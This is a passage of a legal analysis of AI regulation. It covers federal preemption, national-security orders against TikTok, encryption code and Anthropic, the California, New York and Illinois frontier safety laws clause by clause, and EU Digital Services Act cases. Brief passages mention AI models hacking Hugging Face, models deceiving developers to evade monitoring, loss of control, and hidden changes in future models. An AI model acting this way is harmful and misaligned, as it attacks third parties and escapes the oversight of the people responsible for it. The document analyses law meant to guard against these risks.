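In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration, in the introduction to a drug-labeling rule, that federal law displaced state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. This was partly because the agency had not invited comment on the declaration and partly because it did not fit Congress's purposes. An FTC statement on AI would have the same weakness. To show a conflict with the federal ban on deception, the government would have to show that a state law made companies deceive consumers. SB 24-205 did not do that on any ordinary reading, and SB 26-189 has no comparable duty.

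A formal regulation would be stronger, but only within the agency's powers. In 2019 a federal appeals court set aside the FCC's attempt to bar states from passing their own net neutrality rules, because the agency had no authority to impose a blanket ban. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and companies would have difficulty arguing that this authority covers training AI models.

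Statements and orders still have practical effects. A company may sue if it expects federal support, and a state may soften a bill to avoid litigation or keep its broadband money.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by setting national rules for developers and forbidding additional state ones, or by setting a minimum that states may exceed. A law that only barred states from regulating AI would be at greater legal risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may displace state law by regulating private parties but may not order state legislatures not to pass laws. Drafters could probably avoid the problem by giving developers a federal right to operate free of specified state requirements.

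Congress has so far declined to do this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Members of the House have proposed the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, and the White House published a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. None of these proposals had become law when xAI sued Colorado in April, and Cooper and colleagues reported at the end of that month that efforts in Congress had not succeeded. xAI did not rely on a federal AI statute in its Minnesota suit three months later.

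## National-security orders against software and AI companies

The federal government can also act directly against an AI company, usually citing national security. No American court appears to have ruled on an order that stopped a company from training or releasing an AI model. The closest decided cases concern a social media app, encryption code and the Pentagon's exclusion of one company's models from its work.

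### The TikTok ban

In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it by January 19, 2025. The law did not regulate which videos TikTok could show. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

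The justices were unsure whether the law regulated speech, since it was aimed at foreign control of a company. But it would in practice close a platform that 170 million Americans used, so they assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used the version of intermediate scrutiny for laws that do not depend on the content of speech, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary. The interest here was stopping China from obtaining data about TikTok's users.

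TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the company to get data and that lesser measures, such as limits on data sharing, would be enough. The Court deferred to the government on both points because national-security policy often rests on predictions and intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. Congress also feared that China would secretly manipulate what users saw, and a law based on that fear comes closer to regulating content. The Court did not resolve that problem because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data alone.

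The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, partly because they had decided the case quickly. "A law targeting any other speaker would by necessity entail a distinct inquiry," they wrote. An American AI developer has no foreign owner, so it could not avoid a ban by being sold. The ruling would still help a government defend an order halting a model because of what it can do, such as break into computer networks, but it would help much less if officials objected to the model's answers.

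In 2020 President Trump tried to ban TikTok under a 1977 emergency-powers statute, but a federal judge preliminarily blocked the ban because that statute does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". The government won in 2025 with a law that Congress had written for the purpose.

### Export licenses for encryption code

In the 1990s, exporting strong encryption software required a US government license, and posting the code online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because the rules applied to an encryption program he had written and wanted to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1.

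The panel treated source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as a way for programmers to exchange ideas. It therefore considered the licensing system a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which courts distrust more than punishment after the fact. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought national security required it, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and courts could not meaningfully review a refusal. The panel said it was not ruling on all software.

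Advocates still cite *Bernstein* for the idea that code is speech, but the opinion is not a precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in 1999 when it voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains binding in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code but called for intermediate scrutiny, because code also makes a computer do something. It sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the licensing rules met that standard.

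These cases apply less clearly to a trained AI model. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, convey almost nothing to a human reader, so they are more like the machine-readable version of a program. Researchers study weights, however, and a developer could argue that publishing them contributes to science. A ban on publishing a paper about training methods would be much closer to *Bernstein*. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring export licenses for the weights of the most advanced models, but exempted weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

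### What the government ordered against Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supplied American defense agencies since 2024. Its terms barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

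On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26, and the first orders came the next day.

| Order | What it did | Court ruling |
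|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (San Francisco trial court, August 27) |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (same ruling) |
| Designation under Section 3252, a procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts involving national-security systems | Unlawful (same ruling) |
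| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain security law | Removed Claude from the department's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | Upheld 2–1 (D.C. Circuit, September 25) |

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first three orders on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to pause the fourth. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

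The department's lawyers read the orders more narrowly than Hegseth had written them, telling the San Francisco court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military (Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

### Why Anthropic won in San Francisco

Lin's August decision was a summary judgment, which means she found no factual dispute that needed a trial. Anthropic claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

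Much of the evidence came from the government itself. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a high-level security clearance. The day after signing the designation, the department told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

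The government also changed its factual case for the designation. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, the government stopped relying on that theory and argued instead that a future version might contain a hidden change. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model.

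She also ruled for the company on the statute and on due process. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she read it as covering covert acts, not an open dispute over contract terms. The department had not explained why milder measures would fail. It had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before labeling it a security risk, and had shown no emergency that would excuse this.

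### Why it lost in Washington

The 2018 law's definition of risk covers manipulation of a product by any person, while Section 3252 requires an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorized functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On free speech, the majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statutory definition.

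The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes and partly because they read the government's motive differently. The majority's concern about future models has some basis, because a developer shapes a model's behavior in training, and testing may miss a hidden change. But that is true of every AI supplier. If disagreement over terms is enough to single one out, the law gives contractors little protection. Anthropic's petition for rehearing similarly argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

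Anthropic filed the petition on October 13, and it was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion remains in force. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. An earlier appeal of her preliminary injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

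### Can free-speech law protect a developer's safety limits?

Lin's ruling protects a developer from punishment for publicly defending its safety limits, but it does not require the government to buy a model with those limits. She wrote that the department is free to choose another supplier, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

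When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts usually give it more room and weigh its interests against the speaker's. Lin declined to use that approach because the orders went far beyond ending a contract, and Hegseth's covered dealings between private companies. She added that Anthropic would have won under that approach too. If the Pentagon had only let the contract lapse, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

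Hegseth's other threat, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, would have raised a harder question. A company ordered to retrain a model so that it no longer refused certain requests could argue that the order compelled it to speak. A court would then have to accept that training a model is expression, as xAI claimed against Colorado. The same argument can therefore protect developers that want stricter limits than the government does, as well as those that want looser ones. States that defend their AI laws by calling training mere conduct would leave cautious developers with less protection against such a federal order.

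### The reporting rule that never took effect

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that conduct AI training runs using more than 10^26 computing operations or that own very large computing clusters. Developers would have described their plans, how they protected their model weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. The proposal carried out an October 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

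The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use. One section lets the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and the government has long used it to survey industries that supply the military. The department reasoned that because the armed forces would depend on advanced AI, the government needed to know what companies were building and whether it was reliable.

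*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made that kind of reasoning riskier. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the observers they were required to carry. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can also still expressly leave a decision to an agency.

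The words "in his discretion" look like that kind of express permission, so the reporting rule was easier to defend than many rules based on old statutes. Questions about chips and planned training runs resemble an ordinary industry survey. Safety-test results for a commercial chatbot are further from military supply, so a judge might well have decided that Congress did not have them in mind in 1950. Companies could also have challenged the rule as compelled speech, because the Ninth Circuit applies the First Amendment even to confidential reports. A power to collect information is a poor basis for an order to stop training. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear congressional authorization before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, and control over who may build advanced AI would probably qualify.

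### Proposals to halt models

A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited OpenAI models' hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Explicit authority from Congress would answer the *Loper Bright* objection. A developer could still demand notice and a chance to respond, unless the danger was too urgent, and it could challenge as retaliation an order issued soon after it criticized the government.

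A September 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A company would probably argue that this is a licensing system like the one in *Bernstein*. The government would have a stronger defense if the testing had a firm deadline, published standards and quick court review.

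Some campaigners want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power would be the easiest version to defend, because it is clear and does not depend on a model's output. A ban defined by the term "superintelligence" would invite a vagueness challenge, and one that also covered publishing research would face the strongest First Amendment objections.

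## Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, clause by clause

While Congress considers those proposals, three states have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect in stages starting January 1, 2027.

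As of early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have challenged any of these laws in court, and no judge appears to have ruled on their clauses, so any prediction about them relies on rulings about other laws. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A company can raise the First Amendment as a defense when a state sues it, so the first ruling on a frontier safety law could come from an enforcement case like this one rather than a direct challenge to the law.

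### What the laws have in common

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with wording close to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also follows California's law and adds audits.

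All three laws cover frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in one incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

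| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| File a statement before operating | No | Yes | Yes |
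| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only large developers face the main penalties. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents, but it would have trouble showing the threat of enforcement it needs to sue. The laws' narrow scope also makes them easier to challenge on their face than a law covering all AI systems.

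### Publishing a safety framework

A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, outside evaluators, and the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it.

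Most of these topics concern a company's own procedures, so they resemble the moderation policies that Judge Cronan let New York require platforms to report. A court would therefore probably review requirements on topics such as cybersecurity and governance under *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* and uphold them. Extending his ruling to safety procedures is a modest inference.

A developer could object that it has to write the framework as well as publish it, so the law may compel a policy that did not exist. All three legislatures drafted this requirement carefully. California found that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily, and its law requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. On a natural reading, a company that uses no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. A federal court unsure of that reading could ask the California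 Supreme Court, as the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court about the state's hateful-conduct law. New York's frontier law requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic, which leaves less room for a short answer.

### A worked example: how a developer assesses catastrophic risk

The clause on thresholds is the hardest part of the framework to defend. Suppose a developer publishes its testing method. Before each release, it measures whether the model helps people with basic biology training complete more steps of a hazardous laboratory procedure than they could with a search engine. If the improvement exceeds a set amount, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release.

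The threshold clause compels speech, so a judge in California would start from strict scrutiny and ask whether the speech is commercial. In *Sanchez*, the climate case, the Ninth Circuit treated climate-risk reports as noncommercial because they were predictive and value-laden, concerned a contested subject and were only loosely connected to any sale. The clause shares some of these features.

A developer can describe a test and a passing score without predicting the result, but setting the score involves forecasting which capabilities could contribute to dozens of deaths.

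**Value judgments.** SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses, and lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. It has no requirement comparable to the one in SB 261, the climate-risk law, which required companies to say how climate change should affect their business.

California's main weakness is that its law covers a contested subject. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a developer that considers the idea far-fetched must still publish a document about managing it, though it does not have to state a probability. The subject also divides politicians less than climate change does. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

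A developer's safety disclosures concern a model it sells, unlike a retailer's report on storms that might damage its warehouse. A hospital or bank choosing a model could use the information. That connection to a product helps the state, as it did in the drug-price and training-data cases, but it is not enough alone. The reports required by California's design code also concerned a company's own service, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny to them in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024).

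The design code required companies to decide which lawful content harms children. SB 53 excludes risks from information the public can already find elsewhere in a similar form, which removes much of the censorship concern. A developer could still argue that its safeguards will include training a model to refuse some requests, which changes what the model says.

The clause looks more like a description of product testing than a climate forecast, so a judge would probably treat it as commercial speech for models that a company sells, though no ruling has gone that far. The framework must also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which involves no sale. A judge could uphold the duty for released models and apply strict scrutiny to the part on internal use.

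If the speech is commercial, the Ninth Circuit could apply *Central Hudson* and avoid deciding what is "uncontroversial." Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, and the law fits it reasonably well because each developer writes its own framework and may redact secrets. California would still need evidence that this particular duty to publish makes developers safer.

Under strict scrutiny, the developer would probably win. California has a better answer than usual to the argument that voluntary disclosure would be enough, because its legislature found that some companies' voluntary reports were inconsistent or insufficient. But a court could still say that the state should test models itself instead.

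The clause is therefore more likely than not to survive in California, though this is considerably uncertain. New York's version has a better chance because the Second Circuit is more willing to treat a company's account of its own standards as factual. In Illinois, a developer would cite *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), in which the Seventh Circuit rejected a required "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games because the message was subjective and highly controversial. The state could answer that a safety threshold is the developer's own, whereas Illinois designed the sticker.

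### Following the framework

All three laws require a developer to follow its own framework, and the state can penalize it if it doesn't. This requirement regulates conduct, so rational basis review should apply to most of it. Federal rules have long required meat and seafood processors to write and follow hazard plans, and the Federal Trade Commission treats it as deceptive for a company to break its published privacy policy.

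A developer's best objection is that the state compels a statement and then punishes the company for not living up to it. A cautious company would respond by promising as little as possible. The objection is a serious criticism of the policy but a weaker constitutional argument, because the developer chooses its commitments and may change them. A developer could also argue, as xAI did in Colorado, that some safeguards alter a model's outputs and therefore its expression. That argument would be stronger if the state had chosen the safeguards.

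The duty to comply will probably stand. It could outlast the duty to publish, because the statutes define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", whether or not the public can read it. If a court blocked only publication, companies could still have a duty to write and follow a private framework. That would help the state regulators who can demand documents, but outsiders could no longer check whether a company was following its framework.

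### Publishing the results of risk assessments

When it releases a new model, every frontier developer must publish a short report that includes facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. These requirements should easily pass *Zauderer*. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The results clause is the public duty most likely to fail. An assessment may contain both a measurement, such as a model's score on a cybersecurity test, and a conclusion about whether the model is dangerous. The measurement describes a past event and concerns a product. The conclusion resembles the forecasts in the climate-risk reports and the judgments about harm in the design code, and requiring it may also make a company criticize its own product.

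California can point out that the developer conducts the assessment under its own framework and publishes only a summary. But the law requires the framework, so the assessment is not fully voluntary, and the state cannot claim that it collects only opinions the company had already formed. A court might uphold the required summaries of test results but block the required conclusions. SB 53 does not separate the two, but its severability clause covers invalid "applications" as well as invalid provisions, which would help a judge do so.

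Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, but the Ninth Circuit held in the design-code case that confidentiality does not remove a First Amendment problem. The argument that the summaries are commercial speech is weak, because no customer sees them and some of the models may never go on sale. This might be the first reporting duty to face strict scrutiny, though blocking it would spare a developer little publicity.

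### Reporting incidents to the state

A critical safety incident means one of four things under these laws:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

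A developer must give the date of the event, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.

The duty to report AI incidents is likely to survive because it concerns events that have already happened. In the design-code case, the Ninth Circuit did not object to another California law that makes businesses report purely factual data. Federal law requires manufacturers to report dangerous product defects promptly to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and every state has a law on notifying people of data breaches. Companies routinely comply with these rules, and no court appears to have blocked either kind on free-speech grounds. No buyer will read an AI incident report, so calling it commercial speech is awkward,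 and a state would do better to defend it as ordinary regulatory reporting.

A developer would have its best chance against the fourth category. Researchers could disagree about whether a model used "deceptive techniques" and whether its behavior demonstrated greater catastrophic risk. A company might argue that the clause is vague or forces companies to accuse their own products. But a judge could block that category and leave the others in place. If nobody was hurt, a hack like the one OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face would probably count only under this category, so losing it would remove many of the early warnings the states want.

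The reporting deadlines affect the burden on developers more than the level of scrutiny a court applies. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. All three laws allow an amended report later. A court is unlikely to find a 72-hour deadline unconstitutional when the first report can be so short.

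### Independent audits in Illinois

California and New York both considered audits and dropped them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates failed to keep audits in New York's law.

The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version of the signed act, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year and give it unredacted documents, subject to security rules such as a ban on copying. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

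Requiring a company to hire an auditor and open its files regulates conduct, and a court would probably uphold it under rational basis review. Public companies have had to submit to financial audits since the 1930s. The publication requirement is more vulnerable because it makes a company distribute someone else's judgment of its performance, including recommendations it may reject. The state could answer that the company chooses the auditor and may publish its disagreement, and that judging whether a company followed its own framework is closer to stating a fact than estimating danger is. This analysis is largely inference, since no court appears to have ruled on a mandatory public audit of AI safety.

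A vagueness claim might also have some merit. The bill requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have decades of standards for financial accounts and almost none for frontier AI. Illinois has until 2028 to let such standards develop, and a court hearing a challenge before then would have to assess an audit system that does not yet exist.

### Whistleblower protection

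California and Illinois bar frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to fix the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

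The whistleblower protections will almost certainly stand because they regulate employment and allow more speech. A developer could object that an employee might reveal trade secrets, but the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected legal violation. California's law goes further by also covering dangers that violate no rule. It exempts these reports from public-records requests, which addresses much of the concern about secrecy.

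The required notice to employees about their rights is compelled speech, but it states accurate facts about the law. The Second Circuit has accepted a comparable notice on reproductive-health rights. The D.C. Circuit rejected a rule on union-rights posters in 2013, but it relied largely on a federal labor statute.

California lets employees sue over retaliation and requires the developer to prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. The engrossed Illinois bill has no separate penalty for retaliation and creates no private right to sue, so an employee there might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

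### The ban on false statements

The laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a case over a false claim in a sales document or safety report is easy for the state to win.

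The ban also covers statements outside such documents. A chief executive who writes in a newspaper that the company's models could never cause a catastrophe may be making a prediction in a public debate. If a court treated the article as noncommercial speech, strict scrutiny would apply, and under *Alvarez*, the case about false claims to military medals, falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection. The good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was made honestly and was reasonable, so a state could punish a sincere but unreasonable opinion.

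California courts have defined commercial speech broadly in a similar setting. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state supreme court held that Nike's public replies to criticism of its overseas factories were commercial speech, so a consumer could sue over alleged falsehoods. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it.

The ban has many valid applications, so a facial challenge would probably fail under *Moody*. A developer punished for an opinion in an article or in testimony would have a good as-applied defense. The rule on statements about a developer's own compliance is safer, because whether a developer ran the tests it promised is a question of fact.

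### Trade secrets and redactions

A developer may redact published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These provisions remove most of the basis for a takings claim like the one xAI brought against California's training-data law. A company would have to show that complying would reveal a trade secret even after redaction.

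The remaining dispute would be over who decides whether a redaction is "necessary". A state could penalize a company for hiding too much, and the company could reply that compliance would destroy its property. A judge could review the redacted passage in private. A heavily redacted framework also does less to advance the state's interest in informing buyers.

Information has less protection once the government holds it. New York's office may share incident reports with other agencies and "may consider, at its discretion" the risk to trade secrets, while California officials must "strongly consider" it. New York does, however, exempt the shared reports from disclosure. A takings claim would probably have to wait until an agency released a trade secret.

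### Filing before operating

New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that lists its offices, contacts and major owners. A company would have a weak argument if it compared this rule to the encryption licenses in *Bernstein*, because the statutes give officials no stated power to refuse a disclosure statement because of what a model might say. The usual penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees.

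New York's office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" through regulation. A demanding rule could be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the statute, and a developer could sue when the office adopts it.

### Why developers may choose not to sue

The laws mostly require what leading developers already do. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with companies' voluntary practices, according to the Senate analysis. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill even though industry trade groups opposed it. A company that endorsed a law would find it awkward to argue that the law is unconstitutional, and its customers and employees might suspect it of hiding something.

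Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. A developer that defeats one of them may end up with different rules in each state instead of fewer rules. SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what legislators left out, including requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and have safety protocols in place before training. These rules regulate conduct, so the First Amendment would give companies less help against them. Winning a speech case could therefore push a state toward tougher rules.

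A maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit could also expose a plaintiff's internal safety documents, because the plaintiff would have to show which facts it cannot reveal or which opinions it does not hold.

Other potential plaintiffs have fewer reasons not to sue. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53, although an association would need a member that the law covers to sue. xAI has sued over a training-data law, a discrimination law and a nudification ban, but not over the frontier safety laws. It may be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to define commercial speech in xAI's own case. But a judge may doubt that the harm is urgent when a company has complied with SB 53 for almost a year. A challenge to New York's law before January 1 would face the same doubt,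 since the governor signed the amendment in March.

### How redrafting could protect the weaker clauses

Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed law can set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. Legislatures could reduce that risk by amending a few clauses now, though each change would give the public less.

| Clause | Possible change | What the public would lose |
|---|---|---|
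| Risk-assessment results | Require the tests, dates and scores, and whether the model crossed the developer's own threshold | The company's overall view of the danger |
| Thresholds | State that a developer may use its own definitions and may report that it has set no threshold | Some ability to compare developers |
| Internal-use summaries | Require a log of defined events, such as attempts to disable monitoring | Warnings that depend on expert judgment |
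| False statements | Outside sales documents and required reports, punish only knowing or reckless falsehoods | A remedy for careless claims in public debate |
| Published audits | Publish the finding on compliance and send the full report to the state | Detailed criticism and recommendations |

The change to the results clause would help most, because a past score and the company's existing threshold are facts. A company could choose an easy test or a generous threshold, but outside experts could see both and criticize them. The state could also require developers to keep the underlying records so investigators could check the published score.

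A legislature could also write each duty so that it works without the others. New York's severability clause confines a ruling to the part of the law at issue, but it cannot preserve a requirement that depends on text a court has blocked. If the compliance duty referred to a developer's internal safety protocols instead of its published framework, a ruling against publication would leave that duty intact. If a court rejected the risk reports, a state could still require the tests and publish its own findings, though it would have to pay for the staff and equipment.

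## EU court rulings on the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, already requires large online platforms to assess their risks, pay for outside audits and publish the results, much as the state frontier laws do for AI developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties against the largest services. Amazon, Meta, TikTok and several other companies have brought cases over the DSA in the EU courts in Luxembourg. The courts have so far upheld the duties these companies attacked, but Meta and TikTok won a dispute over the kind of legal act the Commission had used to calculate a fee.

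### What the DSA requires of the largest services

The heaviest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each one in a decision addressed to the company. The company must then:

- assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health;
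- reduce those risks, which can mean redesigning the service;
- pay for an independent audit;
- offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling them;
- publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it shows;
- give researchers access to certain data;
- pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee.

Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The law professor Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. According to Peers, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The duties that come with this designation start four months after a company receives notice, so they should apply to ChatGPT from December.

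The first duty resembles California's assessments of harm to children, which the Ninth Circuit found likely unconstitutional. EU judges ask whether a rule interferes with a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and, if so, whether the interference is proportionate to a legitimate aim. They do not use the American speech tests.

### How an annulment action works

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a company can ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul an act of an EU institution. The company has two months from publication or notice of the act, plus ten days for distance. Large companies tend to use the full period. Amazon, for example, sued on July 5, 2023 over a decision dated April 25.

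The main EU institutions and the member states can challenge any binding act. A company can challenge a decision addressed to it, but to challenge legislation directly it must show that the law concerns it individually, which few companies can do. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), an importer of clementines failed this test because anyone could have gone into the same business.

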